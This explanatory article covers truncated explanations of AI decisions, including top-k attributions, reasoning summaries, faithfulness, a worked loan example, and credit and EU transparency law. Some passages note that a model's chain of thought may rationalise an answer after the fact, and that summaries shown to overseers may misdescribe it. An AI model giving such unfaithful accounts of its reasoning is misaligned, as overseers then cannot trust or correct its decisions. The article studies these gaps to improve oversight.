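# Truncated Explanations of AI Decisions and How Much an Overseer Must See

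## What a truncated explanation is

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of what led a system to a particular output. People ask for explanations because they have to act on the output. A loan officer reviews a credit model's approvals, a moderator reviews the posts a classifier removed, and a monitoring program reads a coding agent's working notes while the agent is running. Each is an *overseer*, a person or program that checks an AI system's decision and can accept it, question it or stop it.

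Overseers seldom see the whole account of an AI decision. A credit model may draw on dozens of inputs, for example, while a loan officer's screen lists five. A *truncated explanation* shows only part of a longer available account of a decision. "Available" means that the rest of the account exists, in a database or on a provider's server, and that somebody chose where to stop or left the cutoff at a software default.

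### Three common forms

Many prediction models take a row of inputs, such as income or age, called features. An *attribution* is a number giving one feature's contribution to the model's output, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. A *top-k explanation* lists only the k highest-ranked features. Software usually sets k by default. According to Google Cloud's *The ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT function*, the explanation function in Google's BigQuery database returns five features unless the user chooses another number. It ranks them by absolute size, so a large negative contribution comes ahead of a small positive one. The default is four for SAP's prediction model SAP-RPT-1.6 and ten for tabular data in LIME, an open-source explanation package. The chart in *waterfall plot*, from the documentation of SHAP, another open-source package, also shows at most ten rows by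 default, but it combines the smallest features into one row that gives their total. Defaults like these don't vary with the number of features in the model or the seriousness of the decision.

When the input is text, the features are words or pieces of words, and the display usually colours those that mattered most. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes several ways to score the features. One is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Another is to fit a simple model that approximates the complicated one for inputs similar to this one. For a fact-checking model that compares a claim about the Rodney King riots with a passage of evidence, Sun gives "Rodney", "California" and "USA" as likely highlights. The other words also have scores but appear as plain text, so the reader can't tell a word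 with a middling score from a word with none.

Language models can also write a *chain of thought*, which is text produced while reasoning, before the answer or action. OpenAI says its current reasoning models use internal reasoning tokens (pieces of text) before they respond. A *reasoning summary* is a shorter text, usually written by another model, that a provider shows in place of the chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation page on reasoning in its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, a different model writes the summary, and on recent models the summary is off unless a developer requests it.

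Models also write reasons in ordinary prose, often in a sentence or two after the answer. Such an explanation is truncated when the interface leaves out part of what the model wrote, for example by showing only two of the six reasons it listed. A short explanation is not necessarily truncated, since the model may have written nothing longer.

### A loan decision

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender uses a model to score loan applications and approve any that reach 0.65. The baseline is 0.30, the model's average score without any information about the applicant. One applicant scores 0.74, so the model approves the loan. An attribution method divides the 0.44 difference between the score and the baseline among the ten features on the application form.

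| Feature | Contribution to the score | On the overseer's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.30 | Yes |
| Repayment history | +0.20 | Yes |
| Existing debt | −0.16 | Yes |
| Postcode | +0.07 | No |
| Years in job | +0.06 | No |
| Recent credit enquiries | −0.05 | No |
| Dependants | −0.03 | No |
| Savings | +0.02 | No |
| Account age | +0.02 | No |
| Loan purpose | +0.01 | No |

The overseer here is a loan officer who sees the first three rows, a top-k explanation with k set to three. The rows are ranked by absolute size, as in Google Cloud's function, so existing debt is included even though it counted against the applicant. The other seven rows, including postcode, stay in the lender's system.

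### Completeness, soundness and faithfulness

An explanation's *completeness* is how much of what produced the decision it includes, and its *soundness* is how far what it says is true of the decision. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed the two terms from formal logic and described them as "the whole truth" and "nothing but the truth". "Income raised this applicant's score" is sound because it is true, but incomplete because it leaves out nine other contributions, including the debt that lowered the score.

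The music recommender that Kulesza and colleagues built shows how a designer can reduce an explanation's completeness or soundness without reducing the other. The recommender found fifteen listeners with tastes like the user's, then ran candidate songs through 100 decision trees (branching sets of rules) that together predicted whether the user would like them. To reduce completeness, the researchers showed only five of the similar listeners and left out the overview of the algorithm. To reduce soundness, they trained a single tree to imitate the hundred and explained that tree instead. In the least sound version, this tree was a rule about one feature of the song, and the recommender had never used that rule.

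*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches the process that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and assumes it describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. They add that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that strict faithfulness is out of reach and that every method will fail a yes-or-no test.

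An account can be unfaithful because it is incomplete, meaning it omits features that were important, or because it is unsound, meaning it presents unimportant features as important. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers want from explanations, finds that some measures of faithfulness penalise the first failure and others the second. A single faithfulness score can therefore hide which failure occurred. This matters for a truncated explanation because cutting a list short reduces completeness first.

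Other definitions are based on what the reader can do with the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether people who have read an explanation predict the model's answers to similar questions better than people who have not. This is a demanding test for the loan officer's screen, because nothing on it would lead the officer to expect a different score for an otherwise identical applicant from another postcode. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) describes a weaker standard, *decision fidelity*, which requires only that someone could derive the right decision from the input and the explanation. An explanation can have high decision fidelity while omitting relevant features. In hiring, for example, an explanation based on qualifications might point to the correct outcome without mentioning that the model also used gender.

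The term "completeness" is not used uniformly. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, uses it to mean how well an explanation generalises beyond the case it was made for. This is different from including every factor, because an explanation could list every factor in one loan decision and apply to no other loan.

### What the full account misses and what the display drops

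Information can be lost at two points between a decision and its overseer. An explanation method, or the model itself, produces a full account that may already omit part of what produced the decision, which is called *capture loss*. The display then shows only part of that account, and the information it leaves out is called *display loss*.

The loan table can leave out how features interact, even though its ten numbers account for the score. Suppose the model penalizes debt less when income is high. The attribution method has to divide this joint effect into separate numbers for income and debt, so a reader of all ten rows would still not know about the interaction. Sun makes the same objection to highlighted words. "Rodney" affects the fact-checking model's output because the name occurs in both the claim and the evidence, and separate scores for each word cannot express the match. Some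 methods score pairs of words or phrases for this reason.

Checking that the attributions add up does not show whether the model itself works by adding. Google Cloud's function reports an approximation error, which compares the sum of the attributions with the difference between the baseline and the prediction. For exact attribution methods, this error is zero whether or not the model is additive.

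LIME measures capture loss more directly. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, fits a simple linear model to the results, and returns a score for how closely the linear model fits. But the choice of k, the number of features requested, changes both what the account captures and what the overseer sees, because LIME selects its features before the final fit. Requesting three features instead of ten produces a new fitted model, whose weights may differ from those of the top three in the longer list.

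Some capture loss is unavoidable. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning, "so it by definition loses information". A chain of thought has the same weakness, although it looks like the reasoning itself. Sun warns that a coherent chain of thought may rationalise an answer after the fact and leave out the factors that influenced it. Publishing every word of such a text would eliminate display loss but leave capture loss unchanged.

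Display loss and capture loss require different checks. Anyone with access to the full account can measure display loss by comparing that account with what the screen shows. Measuring capture loss requires experiments on the model, such as changing an input and checking whether the decision changes. An institution that responds to every concern about explanations by adding rows to the screen addresses only display loss.

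How an explanation is shortened also affects whether it stays sound. If a designer deletes seven rows from the loan table, the remaining three are as accurate as before. But a reasoning summary contains new sentences written by another model, which can misdescribe the chain of thought, so the summary can be unsound as well as incomplete.

Overseers may not sense that anything is missing. Korman and a co-author, in *New theory on explanatory completeness*, start from the premise that all explanations are incomplete and ask why people find some more complete than others. They propose that an explanation seems complete when its causes and effects fit into a single integrated mental model. If they are right, people judge completeness by how well the parts they can see fit together, and income, repayment history and debt fit together very well.

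### Why people shorten explanations

The simplest reason to truncate an explanation is to save the user's time. Kulesza and colleagues observe that users have limited time and interest, so every addition to an explanation takes some of their attention. They also cite a theory that people will read a demanding explanation if they expect the benefit to exceed the effort, which suggests that the tolerable length depends on the stakes. Developers of language models also truncate explanations to keep the raw reasoning private, and Anthropic's stated purpose for this is "preventing misuse".

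Short explanations may also be what people naturally want. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) reviewed work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things, and concluded that they rarely if ever expect a complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a possibly endless supply and treat those as the explanation. Full causal histories are too large to take in. Miller cites an analysis of a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident, which found a causal chain of more than 20 events and 30 causes. On this view, giving someone a causal chain is only causal attribution, because explaining also requires selecting among the causes.

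Conversational norms also favor leaving things out. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed, as one of his maxims for cooperative talk, that speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Extra information can change how people judge the rest. In an experiment that Miller recounts, people predicted a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, either 3 or 31, and their predictions became less extreme when the researchers added irrelevant facts about him. The effect disappeared once participants learned that the facts had been selected at random. Evidently they had assumed that people mention facts for a reason. The same assumption can mislead readers of a truncated explanation, who may conclude that postcode did not matter because the explanation leaves it out.

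Miller's findings support selection, but they give much less support to the way software selects. People choose causes that answer a question, which is nearly always why one outcome occurred instead of another. Miller gives the example of a program that classifies arthropods. If asked why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, the program should cite the eight legs. If asked why it labelled another picture a fly and not a beetle, it should cite the eyes and ignore the legs, since flies and beetles both have six. People also favour abnormal causes over ordinary ones. Faulty seals explain the loss of the Challenger space shuttle better than atmospheric oxygen does, although the explosion needed both. A ranking by absolute attribution takes no account of contrast or abnormality.

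Human selection also presumes some goodwill. Miller notes that the explainer and the listener can want different things, and that an explainer who wants trust may do better to give a convincing explanation than the most likely one. An overseer, who can stop a decision, has more reason than most listeners to care who made the selection and why.

The loan officer's three rows are a reasonable answer to the general question of what moved the score most. But they don't help if the officer wants to know why this applicant scored higher than another with the same income, repayment history and debt, because the difference comes from something in the other seven rows.

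## What the overseer has to judge, and what the law says people must be told

How much of an explanation an overseer needs to see depends on the question they have to answer. Three rows on a loan officer's screen may be enough for one task and useless for another. One officer may need to confirm that an approval follows the lender's rule, another to check whether applicants' neighbourhoods affect their scores, and a third to tell an applicant how to qualify for a larger loan. A designer who sets k, the number of rows shown, before choosing the question can't tell whether the number is right.

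### A definition of "enough"

Suppose the question has a definite answer, such as yes or no. The *correct verdict* is the answer a careful reader of the whole account would give. An overseer who sees only part of the account has to allow for every possible hidden part that fits what is shown. The shown part is *enough* for the question when the correct verdict would be the same for at least a fraction 1 − d of these possible hidden parts, where d is the error the institution will tolerate.

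In symbols, let s be the shown part, h a hidden part compatible with it, and V(s, h) the correct verdict given both. Then s is enough if some answer v satisfies

P(V(s, h) = v) ≥ 1 − d.

If d is 0.05, an officer who answers v whenever s is on the screen will be wrong at most one time in twenty. If d is zero, nothing in the hidden part could change the answer.

The loan calculations below estimate the probability by treating all compatible hidden parts as equally likely, which is the simplest choice. In real applications, some hidden parts are more likely than others, because people with high incomes tend to have savings too. A lender with good records can get a better estimate by finding past applications with similar visible rows and counting how often their full accounts lead to the same verdict. The tolerance d is a policy choice, and it should be smaller when mistakes are more serious.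 A lender might accept one wrong answer in ten when advising applicants but want far fewer when checking for unlawful discrimination.

This definition covers only what is lost by shortening the display. If all ten rows would lead a reader to the wrong verdict, a screen that leads to the same wrong verdict still counts as enough. The definition also describes what a careful reader could conclude, which may differ from what real officers conclude.

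### Three questions about one loan

The approval is correct, in the narrow sense, if the score reached the lender's line of 0.65. To check this, an officer can add the three visible contributions to the baseline, which gives 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.64. That is just short of the line, so the answer depends on the seven hidden rows. The officer knows from the ranking that none of them is larger than 0.16 in either direction, but their total could still be well above or well below zero. If every combination is equally likely, the score reaches 0.65 in a little under half of them, so the officer can do little better than guess.

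Adding rows can fix this, but the officer would need to see eight of the ten to be certain that the remaining two could not pull the score below the cutoff. Printing the total score of 0.74 would show that the score is above the cutoff without any extra rows.

Whether the lender *should* approve the loan is a harder question. No list of contributions can settle it, because knowing what moved the score doesn't tell the officer whether the applicant will repay. The list can still help the officer decide what to check. If the income figure were false and its contribution of 0.30 disappeared, the score would drop to 0.44, so the payslips are worth checking.

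The officer may need to judge whether postcode played a role, but postcode ranks fourth and isn't among the three rows on the screen. The question needs a threshold, because a model that uses postcode will nearly always give it some tiny contribution. Suppose the lender counts any contribution of 0.05 or more, positive or negative, as a role. The true contribution is +0.07, so the correct answer is yes, but the officer can only work out that it lies between −0.16 and +0.16. If every value in that range is equally likely, "yes" is right in 69% of cases and "no" in 31%, so the three rows are not enough if the tolerated error rate is below 31%.

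The total score barely helps here. Raising k to four would show postcode for this applicant, but postcode might rank eighth for the next one. A lender that cares about postcode needs a row that shows it whatever its rank.

The three rows on the screen are enough, even with d at zero, to identify what lowered the applicant's score most. Existing debt took off 0.16, and because the rows are ranked by size, no hidden row can have taken off more. But the three rows don't include everything she could change. They omit recent credit enquiries, which took off 0.05 and which she could reduce by waiting before she applies elsewhere. The contributions also don't show what paying off half the debt would do to the score. To find that out, someone has to run the model again with the lower figure.

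### Who has a legal right to what

Most of the law on explaining decisions protects the applicant, not the loan officer. The main US rules concern credit. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions about people, and the AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they must receive | Status in December 2026 |
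|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | People denied credit | The principal reasons | In force |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | People denied credit partly because of a credit score | The score and up to four key factors, sometimes five | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using high-risk systems | Instructions, and help with interpreting outputs | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
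| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing high-risk systems | The means to understand, interpret and override | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain high-risk decisions | The AI system's role and the decision's main elements | Dated 2 August 2026, but with doubts about its effect |

None of these rules sets a measure of completeness, such as a minimum share of the score that the listed reasons must account for. The US credit rules come closest to giving a number.

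### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people a right to reasons when a lender turns them down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*) requires the lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, doesn't set a number of reasons that a lender must give, but it advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful" to the applicant. It also forbids a lender that uses a scoring system to leave out any factor that was a principal reason, so a lender with five principal reasons has to give all five. But the bureau doesn't define "principal", which leaves lenders a good deal of discretion.

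Regulation B is stricter about soundness than about completeness. The reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to give that as a reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

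The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the passing mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

The reasons listed for a refusal can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the lender in the loan example raised its approval line to 0.80, so that the applicant's 0.74 became a refusal, and treated the contributions as factor scores. If people who had just passed averaged +0.40 on income and −0.14 on debt, her income contribution of +0.30 would be 0.10 below their average, and her debt contribution of −0.16 only 0.02 below. Income would be listed ahead of debt as a reason for refusal, even though it raised her score above the baseline more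 than any other factor. The officer's screen would also list income first, but as a point in her favour. Comparing her with people who just passed also provides the contrast that Miller found people look for in an explanation.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score in turning down an applicant must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that hurt it, or five if the number of enquiries on the credit report is one of them. The bureau warns that this list, which explains the score and not the lender's decision, does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

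All of this applies when the outcome is bad for the applicant. A lender can announce an approval just by handing over the credit card or the money. The successful applicant in the original loan table would have no right to reasons under Regulation B, and neither would the loan officer.

In 2022 the bureau applied these rules to complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender can't give the reason for a denial, according to a law firm's alert, Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau revoked dozens of guidance documents at once. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, but the act and Regulation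 B still require accurate principal reasons, so a lender whose model can't supply them still has a legal problem.

A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), covers how lenders that use AI or complex credit models may use the bureau's sample forms for these notices. Anyone who plans to rely on it should first check that the bureau hasn't withdrawn it too, for example in the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026.

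### Meaningful information under the GDPR

The GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much information that requires in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025).

The dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least a sufficient statement of why it could not. She then went to another court to enforce that decision. That court did not know what the company had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

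According to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles behind the decision but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. If trade secrets prevent this, proceedings can take place in private, so a judge may examine material that the customer never sees.

Under the ruling, it matters more that an explanation is useful than that it is long. The formula would be more complete in one sense, but few customers could learn from it what had happened to their application. Telling a customer that the result would have been positive with a somewhat higher income would probably fit the ruling better, and it takes only one sentence. But a requirement to explain procedure and principles doesn't specify how many factors a company must list or how to calculate whether it has listed enough.

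The right can apply even when the company that calculates a score leaves the final choice to someone else. The law firm Arthur Cox traces this to the Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment, under which a credit score can count as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. So a lender can't assume that having an officer make the final decision removes the applicant's right to an explanation of the score.

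### Overseers and applicants under the AI Act

Of these laws, only the AI Act has rules for overseers. It distinguishes a system's *provider*, usually its developer, from its *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, notes that they include assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. The loan officer's model would therefore be high-risk.

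The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". "Complete" describes the instructions, not the explanation of any one decision, so a provider could write complete instructions for a system that shows three reasons per decision. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks, human oversight measures and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

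The European Commission's text of *Article 14* sets out the duties towards the overseer. The people assigned to oversight must, "as appropriate and proportionate", be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and be able to disregard the output, reverse it or stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

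Article 14 rightly starts from what an overseer can do, which fits the definition of "enough" better than a count of the reasons shown on a screen. But it doesn't specify how much error is tolerable or how to test whether an interpretation is correct. It also requires correct interpretation "taking into account" the tools available, which a provider with poor tools might read as permission to expect less.

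The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives applicants their own right to an explanation. For most kinds of Annex III system, it covers people who face a decision that a deployer based on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A list of the model's top features would not cover all of that. If a loan officer had overruled the model, for instance, the main elements would presumably include the officer's reasons.

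The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it. According to an academic commentary from AlgoSoc, this is one reason the right may have limited practical effect, since it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. "Main elements" is also no easier to measure than "principal reasons".

### When the AI Act duties start

The EU amended the act in July 2026, postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), Articles 13 and 14 now apply to Annex III systems, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, they apply from 2 August 2028, also later than planned. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributed the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and guidance and in setting up national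 authorities. The standards may eventually give more detail on what an overseer needs to see, but for now a lender has little beyond the wording of the articles.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. It is therefore uncertain whether an applicant can use the right between those dates.

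The act may also not cover some older systems. Under the amended Article 111, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start only if the design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this exempts a private lender from Article 86 as well as Articles 13 and 14 while it keeps using an older credit model without a major redesign. For such a lender, the GDPR is the safer guide to what applicants can demand today.

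### Arguments for and against short notices

The case for short notices is strongest for applicants. Someone who has been turned down wants to know what to dispute or fix, and four accurate reasons are easier to act on than forty. Extra reasons take time to read and can dilute the important ones, as the irrelevant facts did in the student-grades experiment. Many of the omitted factors also have little effect. In the loan table, the purpose of the loan moved the score by 0.01, which hardly any applicant would benefit from knowing.

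The bureau's commentary, however, offers no evidence for the figure of four, which stays the same however large the model is. If sixty features each take 0.01 off a score, no four of them are principal in any useful sense, and a notice that names four accounts for 0.04 of a 0.60 reduction. The applicant may also waste her time. If a lender mentions only her poor credit record, she may spend a year repairing it and then be turned down again because her loan is too large for the value of the house. The ban on leaving out principal reasons should prevent this, but she can't check whether the lender obeyed it.

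Lenders also choose the method that produces the list of reasons. Regulation B allows them to compare an applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants, and the two methods can rank the same factors differently. A lender that dislikes one list can look for a permitted method that gives another, and every reason on the new list may still be true.

On balance, a short notice is better for applicants, as long as it contains every principal reason. This argument doesn't apply to overseers. A loan officer checking for discrimination needs to know about postcode even if it ranks ninth, and the bureau's remark about four reasons concerns what helps an applicant. Regulation B doesn't stop a lender from sending the applicant four reasons while giving its own reviewer all ten rows.

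## Calculating the share of a decision that the top features explain

A lender that shows its loan officer three rows out of ten can at least report how much of the score those rows account for. In the loan table, that share is 72%, 77% or 130%, depending on which numbers are divided.

### Contributions that add up

A percentage needs a total. An *additive attribution* method supplies one, because its contributions sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. If f(x) is the output for input x, φ₀ is the baseline output, and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, then

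f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ.

For the loan, 0.74 = 0.30 + 0.44. *The Explanation Game* (2019) says the baseline is usually the model's average output or its output for a neutral input, such as an empty string for a text classifier.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, reach this total by averaging. Imagine giving the model an applicant's features one at a time, in random order. The output starts at the baseline and moves up or down with each new feature. A feature's Shapley value is the average movement it causes over all possible orders:

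φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. v(S) is the model's expected output when it has only the features in S, and the fraction with factorials is the chance that exactly those features come before i in a random order. In any single order, the changes in output add up to the final score minus the baseline, so their averages over all orders do too. Game theorists call this property *efficiency*.

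Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, but the number doubles with each extra feature. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features. Above that number, software samples some of the subsets or uses shortcuts that work for particular models, such as decision trees.

*Integrated gradients*, a method for neural networks, changes all the features together. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. At each point they measure how fast the output changes with each feature, and they add up these rates along the way:

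φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the contributions again sum to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*, an unfortunate name because a list can have the property and still omit much of what produced the decision. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, uses a third name, *local accuracy*. Here, "adding up" replaces all three names.

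Some popular methods produce scores that don't add up to the change in the model's output. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with the output 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, which levels off as x grows. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a method that uses only that slope gives the feature almost no credit. Hiding one feature at a time and recording the change doesn't produce scores that add up either. These scores have no fixed total, so expressing the top features' share as a percentage means little.

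Even for a method that adds up, only the full list has to do so, which implies nothing about the top three rows. Ranking by absolute size provides a weak guarantee that the top k of n features account for at least k/n of the total absolute movement in the score, since their average size can't be below the overall average. Three rows out of ten must therefore account for at least 30%. If a model had sixty equally important features, three rows would account for exactly 5%.

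### Why the loan table gives three different answers

The *share explained* is the fraction of the difference between the model's output and the baseline that the attribution method credits to the items shown. The officer's three rows contribute 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.34 of the 0.44 difference, a net share of 77%.

Another approach ignores the signs. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines a feature's fractional contribution as its absolute value divided by the sum of all the absolute values. The three rows then account for 0.66 of 0.92, or 72%, which is their absolute share.

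A lender might prefer to list only the factors in the applicant's favour. The three largest are income, repayment history and postcode, which together contribute 0.57, or 130% of the 0.44 difference.

All three calculations are correct. The last figure exceeds 100% because its numerator includes only contributions in the applicant's favor, while its denominator is the total after subtracting the 0.24 that counted against the applicant. Dividing by the 0.68 of positive contributions instead would give 84%. The net share has a milder form of the same problem because positive and negative contributions cancel, both among the features shown on the screen and among those left out.

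The effect is easier to see as the list grows:

| Rows shown | Net share | Absolute share | Baseline plus rows shown | Against the 0.65 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 33% | 0.60 | Refuse |
| 2 | 114% | 54% | 0.80 | Approve |
| 3 | 77% | 72% | 0.64 | Refuse |
| 4 | 93% | 79% | 0.71 | Approve |
| 5 | 107% | 86% | 0.77 | Approve |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0.74 | Approve |

An officer who adds up two rows would approve the loan, but one who adds up three would refuse it. The net share also rises and falls as rows are added, so a higher share doesn't mean that less is missing. At four rows it is 93%, even though the six hidden rows moved the score by 0.19 in total, 0.11 up and 0.08 down. The net share also becomes absurd when an applicant scores close to the baseline. If someone scores 0.31 and income contributed +0.30, income alone "explains" 3,000% of the difference from the baseline.

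The absolute share is the better headline figure because it always lies between 0 and 100% and never falls as rows are added. But it doesn't show whether the hidden rows could change the result, so the lender should also print their totals. The officer's screen could read: "These three factors account for 72% of the movement in the score. Five others raised it by 0.18 and two lowered it by 0.08." The officer can then add 0.18 to 0.64 and subtract 0.08 to get the real score of 0.74. Printing the two totals separately is better than printing their sum, because large hidden contributions in opposite directions could cancel out in the sum.

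Bhatt and colleagues also measure how evenly the contributions are spread. They take the fractional contributions p₁ to pₙ and calculate their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one feature has all the credit and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n features have equal credit. For the loan, it is 1.86, and the maximum for ten features is 2.30. The credit is as spread out as it would be across 6.4 equal features, which helps explain why a list of three leaves out over a quarter of the movement.

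Bhatt and colleagues favor low entropy because people can't process much information at once, and they describe ways to combine several attribution methods into one explanation with lower entropy. For a lender choosing how many features to show, entropy is more useful as a warning, since a high value means a short list will leave out a lot. If the lender picks or blends methods to lower entropy, the top three features will usually have a larger share, even though the model hasn't changed.

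### Baselines, interactions and correlated features

Any share depends on choices made before the features are ranked, starting with the baseline. Suppose the lender measured the applicant against the average approved applicant, who scores 0.70, instead of the average for everyone. The contributions would then add up to 0.04 instead of 0.44. Their signs can change too, as income's did in the refusal example when the lender compared the refused applicant with people who had just passed. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment with integrated gradients in which changing the baseline from zero to the average input reversed the sign of most features' contributions. They don't regard this as an error, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered, but they expect people to state which baseline they used.

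When features interact, methods can disagree about the top feature's share even if they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because that input determines the output all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half, because the output rises only when the second input is added, and each input comes second in one of the two possible orders. The top feature therefore explains 100% of the output under one method and 50% under the other. They concede that it is "somewhat subjective" which result to prefer.

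Because of interactions, adding up the visible rows also doesn't show what the model would do with those features alone. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, and each has a baseline of zero. Each input gets a contribution of 0.5, so a reader who sees only the first row would expect an output of 0.5. But if the second input goes back to zero, the output is zero. The 0.64 in the loan example has the same weakness, because it is a sum of contributions and nobody has run the model on an applicant with only those three features.

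When features are correlated, it is hard to decide what it means for one to be absent. To work out what income adds, a Shapley method needs the model's output without income. It can replace the applicant's income with incomes drawn from all applicants, or only with incomes typical of people whose other details match this applicant's. Suppose savings rise and fall exactly with income, and the model uses only income. The first approach gives savings no credit, while the second gives savings half the credit because knowing someone's savings reveals their income. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of Shapley value can differ by an arbitrary factor, so a feature's Shapley value is definite only once someone states which approach they used.

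The share also depends on how the lender divides up its data. If the form recorded salary, bonus and rental income separately, each might contribute 0.10 in place of the single 0.30 for income. The top three contributions would then be 0.20, 0.16 and 0.10, and their absolute share would drop from 72% to 50%, even though the applicant, her score and the decision would be unchanged.

Given so many choices, different methods often produce different lists. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Their checklist for reporting attributions includes the baseline, how researchers treated absent features, how they grouped features, and whether they applied a threshold before displaying the results. It should also include how much the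 threshold removed.

### Whether the top features are enough to produce the decision

A share of the score may not be what people need. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, observe that a loan applicant probably cares less about why her score is a particular number than about why it fell below the threshold. For a decision with a threshold, one can instead measure *sufficiency*, which is whether the decision stays the same when only the cited items are kept.

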